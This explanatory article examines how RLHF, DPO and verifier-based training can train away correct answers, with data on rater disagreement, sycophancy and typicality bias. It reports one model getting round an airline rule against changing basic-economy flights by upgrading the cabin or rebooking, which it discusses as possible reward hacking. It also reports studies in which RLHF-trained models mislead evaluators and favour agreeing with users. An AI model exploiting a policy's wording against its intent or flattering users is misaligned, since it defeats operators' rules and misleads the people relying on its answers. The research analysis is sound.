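# When developers mistake unexpected correct behavior for bugs and train it away

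## How correct behavior comes to be marked as an error

Developers train large language models (programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece) partly by having a person or a program grade their answers. Training makes highly graded answers more likely and poorly graded ones less likely. Graders sometimes mark a correct answer wrong because nobody expected it, and training then makes that answer less likely, just as it would a real error.

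In a customer-service test from November 2025, a model was marked wrong for behavior that was arguably correct. τ²-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra, has a language model act as a service agent who must follow written company rules while dealing with simulated customers. In the airline section, some customers with basic economy tickets want to change their flights. The rules forbid this, so the benchmark scores a refusal as correct. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found a way around the restriction. The rules let all passengers, including those in basic economy, change cabin as long as the flights stay the same, and they let passengers in the higher cabins change flights. So the model upgraded the cabin first and then changed the flight, which the benchmark counted as a failure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the technical report published with the model,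 also describes the model cancelling the booking and making a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification".

Anthropic then wrote a corrected version of the airline section. Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on the original and 87.8% on the corrected one. The upgrade trick does not account for all of that gain, because the corrections dealt with several faults in the tasks and the grading, and Anthropic does not say how much each contributed. The comparison with another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more telling. Sonnet scored 70% on the original, level with Opus, but only 77.4% on the corrected version. Anyone comparing the two models on the original test would have missed a difference of about ten points. (Anthropic now advises against using the airline section to compare models at all.)

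Anthropic's two descriptions of the upgrade, published in the same month, leave it unclear whether the benchmark was wrong. The announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" and praised it as "creative problem solving", but added that in other contexts a clever path around a constraint could count as reward hacking, in which a model exploits the wording of a goal and misses its point. The system card was less favorable. It found a gap, which it described as "the letter versus the spirit of instructions", and said that the policy existed to prevent this very outcome.

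Both readings are defensible. The rules allow each step, and the customer pays for the upgrade. But the system card notes that the model could move the passenger back down to a cheaper cabin afterwards. The ban on changing basic economy flights would then have little effect. Which reading is right depends on what the airline wanted, and that isn't clear from the written rules. The behavior stopped once Anthropic added wording that ruled out every path to a modification.

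### How judgments get into a model

The question "Was 1900 a leap year?" can illustrate how the main training methods come to mark correct behavior as an error. The correct answer is no, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Many people remember only the rule about dividing by four and would say yes.

A **base model** is a language model that has learned only to predict text. Its training text includes pages that get 1900 right and pages that get it wrong, so if you sample its answer many times, you will probably see both right and wrong answers. Everything developers do to the model after this stage is **post-training**. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company post-trains ChatGPT by fine-tuning a base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then running reinforcement learning, in which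 the model writes responses and the training makes the higher-rated ones more likely.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to imitate chosen example answers. If the person who writes an example mistakenly thinks that 1900 was a leap year, the model learns to say so. The correct answer is absent from the examples, so it becomes less likely as the wrong answer becomes more likely, even though nobody penalizes it.

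In **reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)**, a rater compares two answers to a question. For the leap-year question, one answer says yes and the other says no, and the rater picks the yes. Developers use many such choices to train a separate **reward model** to predict which of two answers evaluators prefer. The reward model can then score new answers without a rater, and the developers train the language model to earn high scores. If raters tend to prefer the familiar answer, the reward model may also score familiar answers higher on questions that no rater ever saw.

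**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** uses the same pair of answers without a reward model. It adjusts the language model directly to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, even when the rater's preference is mistaken.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** replaces the rater with an automatic check called the **verifier**. For a math problem this is usually an answer key, and for code it is a set of unit tests (small programs that run the code and check the result). The model answers the question many times and earns a reward each time its answer matches the key. If the key has "yes" for 1900, every "no" earns nothing, however good the reasoning.

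Developers combine these methods. Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 with both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model judges the answers. Anthropic also pays crowd workers to choose between answers.

### Four verdicts and two kinds of mistake

An **evaluator** is a person or system that judges an output. The system may be a reward model, a test suite, or another language model. Each judgment falls into one of four categories.

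| | Evaluator accepts it | Evaluator rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is right** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **The output is wrong** | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

Technical papers often call a verifier's false rejection a "false negative" and its false acceptance a "false positive". Training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts and suppresses whatever it rejects, even when the verifier is wrong.

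Regrading old answers gives a rough estimate of how many correct ones an evaluator has rejected. Anthropic did this with BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research in which a language model grades the answers. The grader's instructions had led it to mark some correct answers wrong, so Anthropic rewrote the instructions and regraded existing answers from OpenAI's GPT-5. The score rose from 70.12% to 72.89%. Audits have also found coding tests that reject correct work.

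The best-known illustrations of the two mistakes come from board games. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was so odd that professional commentators at first thought it was an error. Hassabis (2026), DeepMind's head, says in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone turned out to be exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Google, which owns DeepMind, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, and gave the same figure for a winning move that Lee played two games later.

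The commentators' doubts did no harm because of how AlphaGo was trained. It first learned from the games of human experts, then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and training reinforced the strategies that won. If the commentators had graded its moves one by one as it learned, they would presumably have marked down the move they doubted.

The other story is less well supported. As it is usually told, a bug made IBM's chess computer Deep Blue play a strange move in the first game of its 1997 match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who took the move for deep insight and was so worried by it that he lost the match. The bug itself is well documented. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, told Foo (2014) in the radio documentary *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* that the program was losing and had found the move that would hold out longest, but at the last second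 played a random one instead. ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* identifies the random move as Deep Blue's 44th.

There is much less evidence for the claim about what Kasparov thought of the move. The writer Nate Silver argued that Kasparov saw superior intelligence in it, as Boyd (2015) recounts. Campbell had only heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic in the move. Kasparov, through an aide, called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no effect on his play.

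The second game is a better example. Deep Blue played a very strong move that Kasparov had not expected from a computer, and later a poor one that would have let him draw. He resigned instead. Campbell and the aide disagree about the bug, but both say Kasparov missed the draw because he assumed the machine would not make such a mistake. This was a false acceptance by one of the best judges of chess then alive. An evaluator who becomes more lenient toward strange outputs, to avoid rejecting another move 37, will also accept more bad ones.

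### Correct answers and popular ones

An evaluator can falsely reject an answer only if there is a standard of correctness outside the evaluator's own taste, such as the calendar or the result of a finished game of Go. Many judgments in training have no such standard. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models started to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, and set about removing it. The habit was a matter of style. Some people found the goblins charming and others found them annoying, and neither group was making a factual mistake.

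The airline case falls somewhere in between because it mixes a question of fact (what the rules permit) with a guess about what the airline would want. Training mixes the two as well. OpenAI uses reward signals meant to assess, among other things, whether a response is correct, whether it is helpful and safe, and whether users like it, and adds them up with a weight for each. A correct answer can therefore score lower than a wrong one that users like more, even if the correctness signal works perfectly.

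### From a wrong verdict to a lost behavior

Three separate things have to happen: the model does something clever, the developers take it for a bug, and they train it away. Any of these can happen without the next.

1. An evaluator misjudges a correct output.
2. The judgment enters training. It may do so as a reward, or by deciding which examples go into the training data or which checkpoint (a saved version of the model) the developers keep.
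3. The behavior then disappears, or at least becomes rarer.

The airline case may show correct behavior being misjudged, but it does not show that behavior being trained away. The failing grade was a test result, and Anthropic does not report training on it. Several checkpoints of the model found loopholes, and the company responded by correcting the test and advising businesses to write tighter policies. Move 37 is also an example of misjudgment without training to remove the behavior.

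Good evidence shows that judgments about a model's behavior enter its training, although the clearest cases concern style and flattery. OpenAI rewarded mentions of goblins only when ChatGPT's Nerdy personality was on, and that personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. Yet during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI says this happened partly because developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for later fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the rewarded tic. A penalty could plausibly spread in the same way, but this case shows only the spread of a rewarded behavior.

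OpenAI dropped the reward signal and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. It found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, but it didn't report how many harmless examples the filter removed. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added a written instruction to its coding tool to suppress mentions of goblins. The instruction hides the behavior without training it away, and OpenAI published a command that users can run to remove it.

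Developers' judgments also decide which version of a model the public gets. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that an update to its GPT-4o model was slightly off. The company released it anyway because the automatic evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it. The update flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In this case, OpenAI accepted a version it should have rejected. A developer that wrongly rejected a version at the same stage would lose everything that version did well, and outsiders would probably never hear of it.

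Very few published cases outside deliberate experiments show all three steps together. The best documented one is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. One of the model's training problems asked for the area of a triangle. The correct answer was 24 square centimeters, but the label was wrong, and training gave a higher reward for 48. In the published transcript, the model works out 24 several times but keeps writing 48, remarks "I keep writing 48 by accident", and finally submits 48. Anthropic's researchers also found that an internal feature associated with saying "48" was already active during the problem statement, before the model began its working, which suggests that it had memorized the wrong answer.

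So a correct answer received less reward than a wrong one, and the model changed its final answer accordingly. The case is narrow, though, because the label was just wrong, and nobody at Anthropic had looked at 24 and thought it strange. The model's working shows that it could still solve the problem, so it lost only the right final answer to a problem it had trained on. Anthropic writes that it often saw this wavering on problems with incorrect labels, but it gives no number, and it did not see the same behavior in ordinary use during the pilot. The transcript is good evidence that a bad label can override correct reasoning, but it provides little evidence about how often training removes a whole skill.

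Documented cases are scarce partly because documenting one requires knowing the right answer independently, having access to the training rewards, and comparing the model before and after training. Usually only the developer can do the last two. Even the developer needs a reason to look, and in this case it was that the training had only partly worked. If the model had stopped computing 24, the transcript would have contained an ordinary wrong answer to a geometry problem.

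## Why human evaluators reject correct answers

Anyone could catch the wrong label on the triangle problem by solving it on paper. Human raters usually have no answer key. They read a response and form a view of how good it is, so they can reject a correct response because they have no practical way to find out that it is correct.

### What a rater has to go on

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected ratings for its InstructGPT models, the forerunners of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to work out what a stranger wanted before they could say which response was best. They could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear.

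Raters at Google have described tighter conditions. In 2023, people grading its chatbot Bard sometimes had as little as three minutes per response, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which cites Bloomberg. A rater for Gemini, Google's later model, told The Guardian that her limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, as quoted in the blog post *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* reports that from December 2024, Google's contractors could also no longer skip subjects they knew nothing about. The new guideline read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." These accounts come from workers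 and internal documents at one company, so they may not be typical.

A rater with three minutes and no medical training can't check a claim about cardiology, but can see whether it sounds fluent and confident. Even when raters can check an answer, they may check only what is easy. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how engineering and computing students judge programs written by a language model. The students mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. So the researchers built a crude imitation of a student, which approved any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. Its verdicts correlated with the students' at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different students' verdicts. Actual correctness correlated with the students' verdicts at only 0.49.

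Checking programs only with easy tests mostly lets bad programs through, because correct programs pass those tests too. But this shortcut would hurt a good program in a side-by-side comparison, because the rater would give the program no credit for handling the rare inputs on which the other one fails.

### How often raters agree

When raters choose the better of two responses, they disagree roughly a quarter to a third of the time. The earliest figures show less agreement. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with their hired labelers on 38% of sentiment comparisons and 46% of summaries, where guessing would give 25%. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers chose between two summaries, so guessing would give 50%. They agreed with the researchers 73% of the time on average, with a range from about 65% for the least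 proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85%.

The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The researchers who designed the task for an earlier summarization project were no more consistent, agreeing with one another 73% of the time.

More recent figures are no better. *HREF* (2024) reports 67.0% agreement among raters with university degrees and near-perfect approval records. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measures how well crowdworkers and language models agree with the human coders of 14 published papers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, crowdworkers scored 0.199 and language models 0.329.

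These numbers are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem. If two raters' mistakes are independent, they will agree about 73% of the time whether each picks the better response 84% of the time or only 16% of the time. Whether a dissenting rater deserves attention depends on why the raters disagree.

### Why raters disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had rated each pair of responses. Raters clearly split on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then sorted small samples of the split pairs by cause. A split can have more than one cause, and the table leaves out disputes over refusals.

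| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disagreements between raters have no correct side. One prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Raters who preferred different responses had probably interpreted the request differently. When raters disagreed over length or format, their tastes differed.

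Carelessness is different, because there is a right answer and someone has missed it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls this kind of disagreement noise and includes inattention and unclear guidelines among its causes. If most raters are paying attention and slips are random, the dissenting rater is usually wrong, and adding raters will fix the problem. Adding raters helps less when guidelines are unclear, since many raters may misread them in the same way. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, found this in a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people. The raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's replies, but some systematically marked a conversation unsafe because the *user* had said something harmful, even when the chatbot had responded safely.

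Of all these causes, only a difference in expertise makes the minority more likely to be right. This would show up in the "errors" row of the table, since some raters notice an error that others miss, or take it more seriously. Expertise matters in less technical subjects too. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that in 48% of conversations where experts judged the reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. This doesn't mean that half the crowdworkers were wrong, since one was enough for a conversation to count. Experts don't always agree either. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rating emotional support agreed well on how far a reply soothed the user (0.80, where 1 is perfect) but poorly on how far it endorsed the user's view (0.40).

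Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favored one response about as decisively when raters had split as when they had agreed, even when the models were trained on every individual rating and not only the majority's choice.

### When raters lean the same way

If raters only made random mistakes, a correct answer would lose some comparisons but still win most of them. It would lose most of them only if raters tended to favor the wrong answer.

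Tone is one source of this bias. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully labeled a subset themselves for comparison. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them when the answer was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

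The same study contains a fairly clear example of false rejection. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that a model had written for a different question. Raters scored these answers below the ones they were paired with more than 97% of the time, so they were clearly paying attention. But they also marked the misplaced answers as containing more factual errors, although the researchers had told them to judge facts regardless of the question. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression and let it influence their other judgments.

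Raters also tend to prefer responses that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic preference dataset using 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They estimated how much each feature changed the probability that a rater preferred the response. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. However, no single feature shifted the probability by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful responses.

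Sharma and colleagues also tested raters directly with 266 misconceptions. Five crowdworkers, without internet access, compared a reply that explained the mistake with a persuasive reply that endorsed it. They usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The endorsements flattered someone else, so some of the crowdworkers who chose them were presumably persuaded or already believed the misconception.

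The reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human judgments, scored the persuasive falsehood above a brief, unexplained correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the model scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions and less often on the rest.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when biased ratings produce a biased reward model. For a prompt that contains a false belief, each reply that agrees with the belief is paired with each reply that corrects it. If *p* is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing reply in a pair, the log-odds for that pair are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is positive when *p* is above one half. Under the idealized assumptions of unlimited data and a reward model that can match the raters exactly, the reward model scores agreement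 higher on average if and only if the average log-odds across all pairs is positive.

Counting which side wins more pairs can therefore mislead. Suppose one correction competes with ten equally common agreeing replies. Nine of them each beat it 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. In log-odds, the nine contribute about +3.6 in total and the tenth about −4.6, so the reward model scores the correction higher than the agreeing replies on average, even though agreement wins nine of the ten pairings.

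Shapira and colleagues then used public reward models to score replies to factual questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, replies that agreed with the user earned a higher average reward than correct ones. They conjecture that part of the cause is that raters who share the user's misconception see the correction as an error, but they have not tested this.

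The other study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason to think that raters favor agreeable responses less than people often assume. It used a language model to grade how far responses agreed with the user in three preference datasets. In the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues used, raters preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on responses, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws raters from five countries.

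Much of this gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate because the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters still favored agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favored disagreement. The preference for agreement therefore depends heavily on who is rating and what they are asked to do, so "people prefer flattery" is too simple an explanation.

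Training can also make the raters' job harder. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. They compared the evaluators' verdicts on models before and after RLHF. The passage questions appear twice below because they tried two reward models, one fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other to human judgments of this task.

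| Task | All verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passage questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but evaluators approved their answers 6 to 14 points more often. The models were small by current standards and the time limits were strict, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to today's systems.

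Most of these mistakes are false acceptances, but a rater who chooses a wrong answer over a right one is also rejecting the right one. Wen and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, rewarding a model only for being correct. On the passage questions, the model became more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The training had not improved the model's explanations, and evaluators who found them unconvincing tended to choose "unsure".

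### When experts are outvoted

Suppose that 20% of raters are experts who prefer the correct answer 90% of the time. The other 80% prefer it only 27.5% of the time, because the wrong answer reads better. The correct answer then wins

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.275 = 0.18 + 0.22 = 0.40,

or 40% of comparisons. The numbers are invented, but 27.5% isn't outlandish. In the worst case above, evaluators withheld approval from wrong answers only about 30% of the time.

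More generally, let *e* be the share of experts, *p* the probability that an expert prefers the correct answer, and *q* the same probability for everyone else. The correct answer wins most comparisons when

*e* × *p* + (1 − *e*) × *q* > 1/2.

If the non-experts simply guess, *q* is one half, and any number of experts who do better than chance will give the correct answer a majority. If *q* is below one half, the correct answer can lose. With the figures above, experts would have to make up more than 36% of the raters for it to win a majority. Making the existing experts infallible would raise its share only to 42%. Raising the non-experts' accuracy from 27.5% to a little over 40% would be enough, and that might only require giving them more time or a source to check.

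The tally also doesn't show which raters were experts. In this example, experts cast 45% of the votes for the correct answer and about 3% of the votes for the wrong one, so a developer who knew who they were could work out which side to trust. But identifying experts is hard. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which tests people on what the word "they" refers to, crowdworkers who declared expertise in English scored 68.5% and those who didn't scored 69.0%. Local students with relevant training scored 80.8%, although English was their second language.

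### What pooling fixes and what it erases

Developers can often get more reliable judgments by asking several people and taking the majority view. In the 2020 summarization project, pooling three labelers' judgments raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a similar result for hate speech on TikTok. An expert who relabeled 120 items agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% and with individual crowdworkers on an average of 84.6%.

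The benefit was smallest where the crowd was divided. The expert matched the majority on 96.3% of the unanimous items but only 71.8% of the split ones. Pooling also makes the answer that most raters favor more likely to win, even when it is wrong. In the example with the outvoted experts, a single rater would pick the correct answer 40% of the time, while the majority of three independently chosen raters would pick it about 35% of the time.

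Keeping only the majority label also discards the reasons for dissent. Oesterling and colleagues fitted a simple, readable set of rules to each rater's safety judgments to see what each rater was reacting to. Some raters marked a reply unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Others objected to friendly follow-up questions about harmful topics. Safety experts had labeled the example replies safe, but the written policy didn't settle either point, so it is hard to call these raters wrong.

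The researchers then built similar rules for demographic groups and compared them with rules fitted to the overall majority. They found that most groups considered some conversations unsafe that the majority considered safe. Many of these differences are probably about values, and the study does not show that the minority was right. But some involve facts, as when college-educated raters flagged a reply about tea for a cough, perhaps because they read it as medical advice, while raters with a high school education or less considered it safe. If a developer keeps only the majority's label, nobody can later check whether the people who objected knew something the others didn't.

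## How training turns a slight preference into near-certainty

In the example of the outvoted experts, the correct answer won 40% of comparisons and a wrong but more convincing one won 60%. Suppose that before this stage of training, the model gave the correct answer 30% of the time and the wrong one 70%. The standard methods push the correct answer's share down from 30% toward a target that is below 1% at ordinary settings, rather than up toward the 40% of comparisons it won.

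### From votes to rewards

A reward model has to turn choices between pairs into a score for each answer. Developers usually do this with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for analyzing paired comparisons. It gives each answer a reward *r* and assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

exp(*r*_A) / (exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B)).

A's chance of winning divided by B's is exp(*r*_A − *r*_B), so the gap in reward is the natural logarithm of the odds. A 60 to 40 preference means odds of 1.5, so the gap is ln(1.5), or about 0.405. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90 to 10 preference gives a gap of about 2.2.

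At this point the reward model has accurately recorded a mild preference. But if developers then train the language model only to maximize reward, its best strategy is to give the higher-scoring answer every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) gives the example of a 51% to 49% preference, where a model that maximizes reward alone would always give the majority's answer.

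### The penalty for moving away

To hold the model back, developers usually add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model (in RLHF, typically the model after SFT). KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model),

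where β sets how heavy the charge is.

The best possible model under this objective has a simple form, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof. Define a target distribution by multiplying each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then dividing by a constant *Z* so that the probabilities add up to one. With a little algebra, the objective becomes

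β × ln *Z* − β × KL(new model ‖ target).

The first term doesn't depend on the new model. The second is at its highest, zero, when the new model equals the target. So at the optimum,

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β).

The correct answer starts at odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43, and its reward is 0.405 lower than the wrong answer's. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds by exp(−0.405), or about two thirds, and the correct answer's probability falls from 30% to 22%. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by exp(−0.405/0.1), or about 0.017, and the probability falls to 0.7%.

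| β | Raters prefer the wrong answer 60 to 40 | Raters split evenly | Raters prefer the correct answer 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 30% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 30% | 49% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 30% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 30% | 96% |

*Share of correct answers at the optimum, starting from 30%.*

The last column shows why developers might want this sharpening. When raters favor the right answer even slightly, training can take a model from usually wrong to almost always right. The same formula causes the harm in the first column, because it doesn't account for whether the answer raters favor is correct.

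Shapira and colleagues note that the shift shrinks when the starting model hardly ever gives the other answer. This gives correct answers some protection, but it can be weak. At β = 0.1, a model that started out giving the correct answer 99.9% of the time would still give it about 95% of the time, but one that started at 99% would fall to 63%.

The values of β mean little by themselves, because the formula depends only on the ratio of reward to β. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

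DPO has no separate reward model, but it has the same optimum. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) solves the formula above for the reward, which equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, plus a constant. The constant is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. The resulting formula predicts the raters' choices from the language model's own probabilities, so developers can fit the language model to those choices directly. With the same votes and β = 0.1, the target probability for the correct answer is again 0.7%.

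### Where real training stops

These percentages describe the result of perfect training, and real training stops short of it. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) measured how often trained models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Many leading models fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of what perfect training on the same objective would have achieved. DPO rarely changed which of two answers the starting model ranked higher.

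This is less reassuring than it sounds for the worked example, because the wrong answer is already ahead and training only has to widen its lead. The finding is more worrying when raters prefer the correct answer but the starting model favors the wrong one, because DPO would then have to reverse the order and would often fail to.

Developers can also stop training early. Xiao and colleagues accept that this reduces the distortion but point out that some will remain, because the model is still moving toward the same target.

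Best-of-*N* selection is a simpler way to use a reward model. It involves no training, so it has no such gap between theory and practice. The model writes *N* answers, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. If the reward model consistently scores the wrong answer higher, the system returns the correct one only when all *N* answers are correct. If 30% of the model's answers are correct, that happens 9% of the time with two answers and 0.8% of the time with four. Here, a 51-to-49 preference for the wrong answer does as much harm as a 90-to-10 preference.

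Shapira and colleagues tested best-of-*N* on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. As *N* grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward model favored agreeing, and less often on questions where it favored correcting the user.

### A bonus for being typical

The worked example takes the raters' 60 to 40 preference as given, but part of such a preference may come from liking what is familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias and treats it as a cause of mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few typical answers.

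They measured it in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each response's correctness and its overall helpfulness. They picked out 6,874 pairs in which both responses answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Then they checked whether the more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. Their measure of typicality was the average log-probability that a base model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the response. They assumed that

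reward = true quality + α × ln(starting probability),

so that α is the weight raters put on typicality. It came out at 0.57 using one base model, Llama 3.1 405B, and 0.65 using another, GLM 4.5. In more concrete terms, when a response's lead in typicality grew by one standard deviation, its odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 42% to 47%.

In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was the more typical one between 52% and 62% of the time, depending on the dataset and the base model. This evidence is weaker because GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of those datasets and most of them had no separate correctness ratings. Without those ratings, the preferred responses may have been more typical partly because they were better. Even in HelpSteer, two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, so some of the estimated α probably reflects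 real differences in quality.

Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β).

If two answers are equally good, training just raises their starting probabilities to a power greater than one. Suppose the correct answer starts at 30% and the other at 70%. When α equals β, the power is two, so the ratio becomes 9 to 49 and the correct answer falls to about 16%. When α is four times β, the power is five and the correct answer falls to 1.4%. Raters only need to like the correct answer a little less because it is unusual, even if they don't think it is wrong.

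Typicality alone could produce the 60 to 40 preference in the worked example. With starting probabilities of 70% and 30%, an α of 0.48 is enough. Its closeness to the measured 0.57 means little, because the measured value applies to a per-token average over long responses and can't be used directly in a formula for whole-answer probabilities.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

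The remedy in *Verbalized Sampling* is a change of prompt, without retraining. When the researchers asked a model five times for a joke about coffee, it gave the same joke about a mugged coffee each time, because that was the most typical reply to a request for one joke. They then asked for five responses at once, each with its probability, which made a varied set the most typical reply.

In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse by an automatic measure. The researchers also had people rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

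| Task | Asking for one | Asking for several | Asking for several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for several. The probabilities made more of a difference for poems and stories.

The test most relevant to the loss of correct answers used questions with many right answers, such as naming a US state. Across 100 responses, direct prompting covered 10% of the valid answers on average, asking for several answers with probabilities covered 67%, and asking for a plain list covered 64%. The share of correct responses fell from 100% to 96%.

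Zhang, Yu and colleagues also tried the method on Tülu 3, a model whose developers released versions from each training stage. After DPO, direct prompting for poems retained 24% of the base model's diversity, while the new prompt retained 67%. So training had made many possible answers rare in direct replies without erasing them, at least for poems. Someone looking for a correct answer that the model rarely gives may be able to recover it this way, although they would still have to work out which of the five answers is correct. The method also takes more compute, and weaker models sometimes write worse answers with it.

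### Whether the target itself is narrow

Better preference data might reduce typicality bias, but GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective can narrow a model's answers even with perfect data. They use the formula for the optimum to compare answers two at a time.

If two answers start out equally likely, a small difference in reward becomes an enormous difference in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common, and at that value a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. If two answers earn the same reward, their probability ratio stays what it was in the starting model, whatever β is. Correct answers usually earn equal rewards in RLVR, so a rare correct solution doesn't gain on a common one. They conclude that the target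 distribution often has a single peak, and that a model whose answers collapse may have been trained exactly as the objective specifies.

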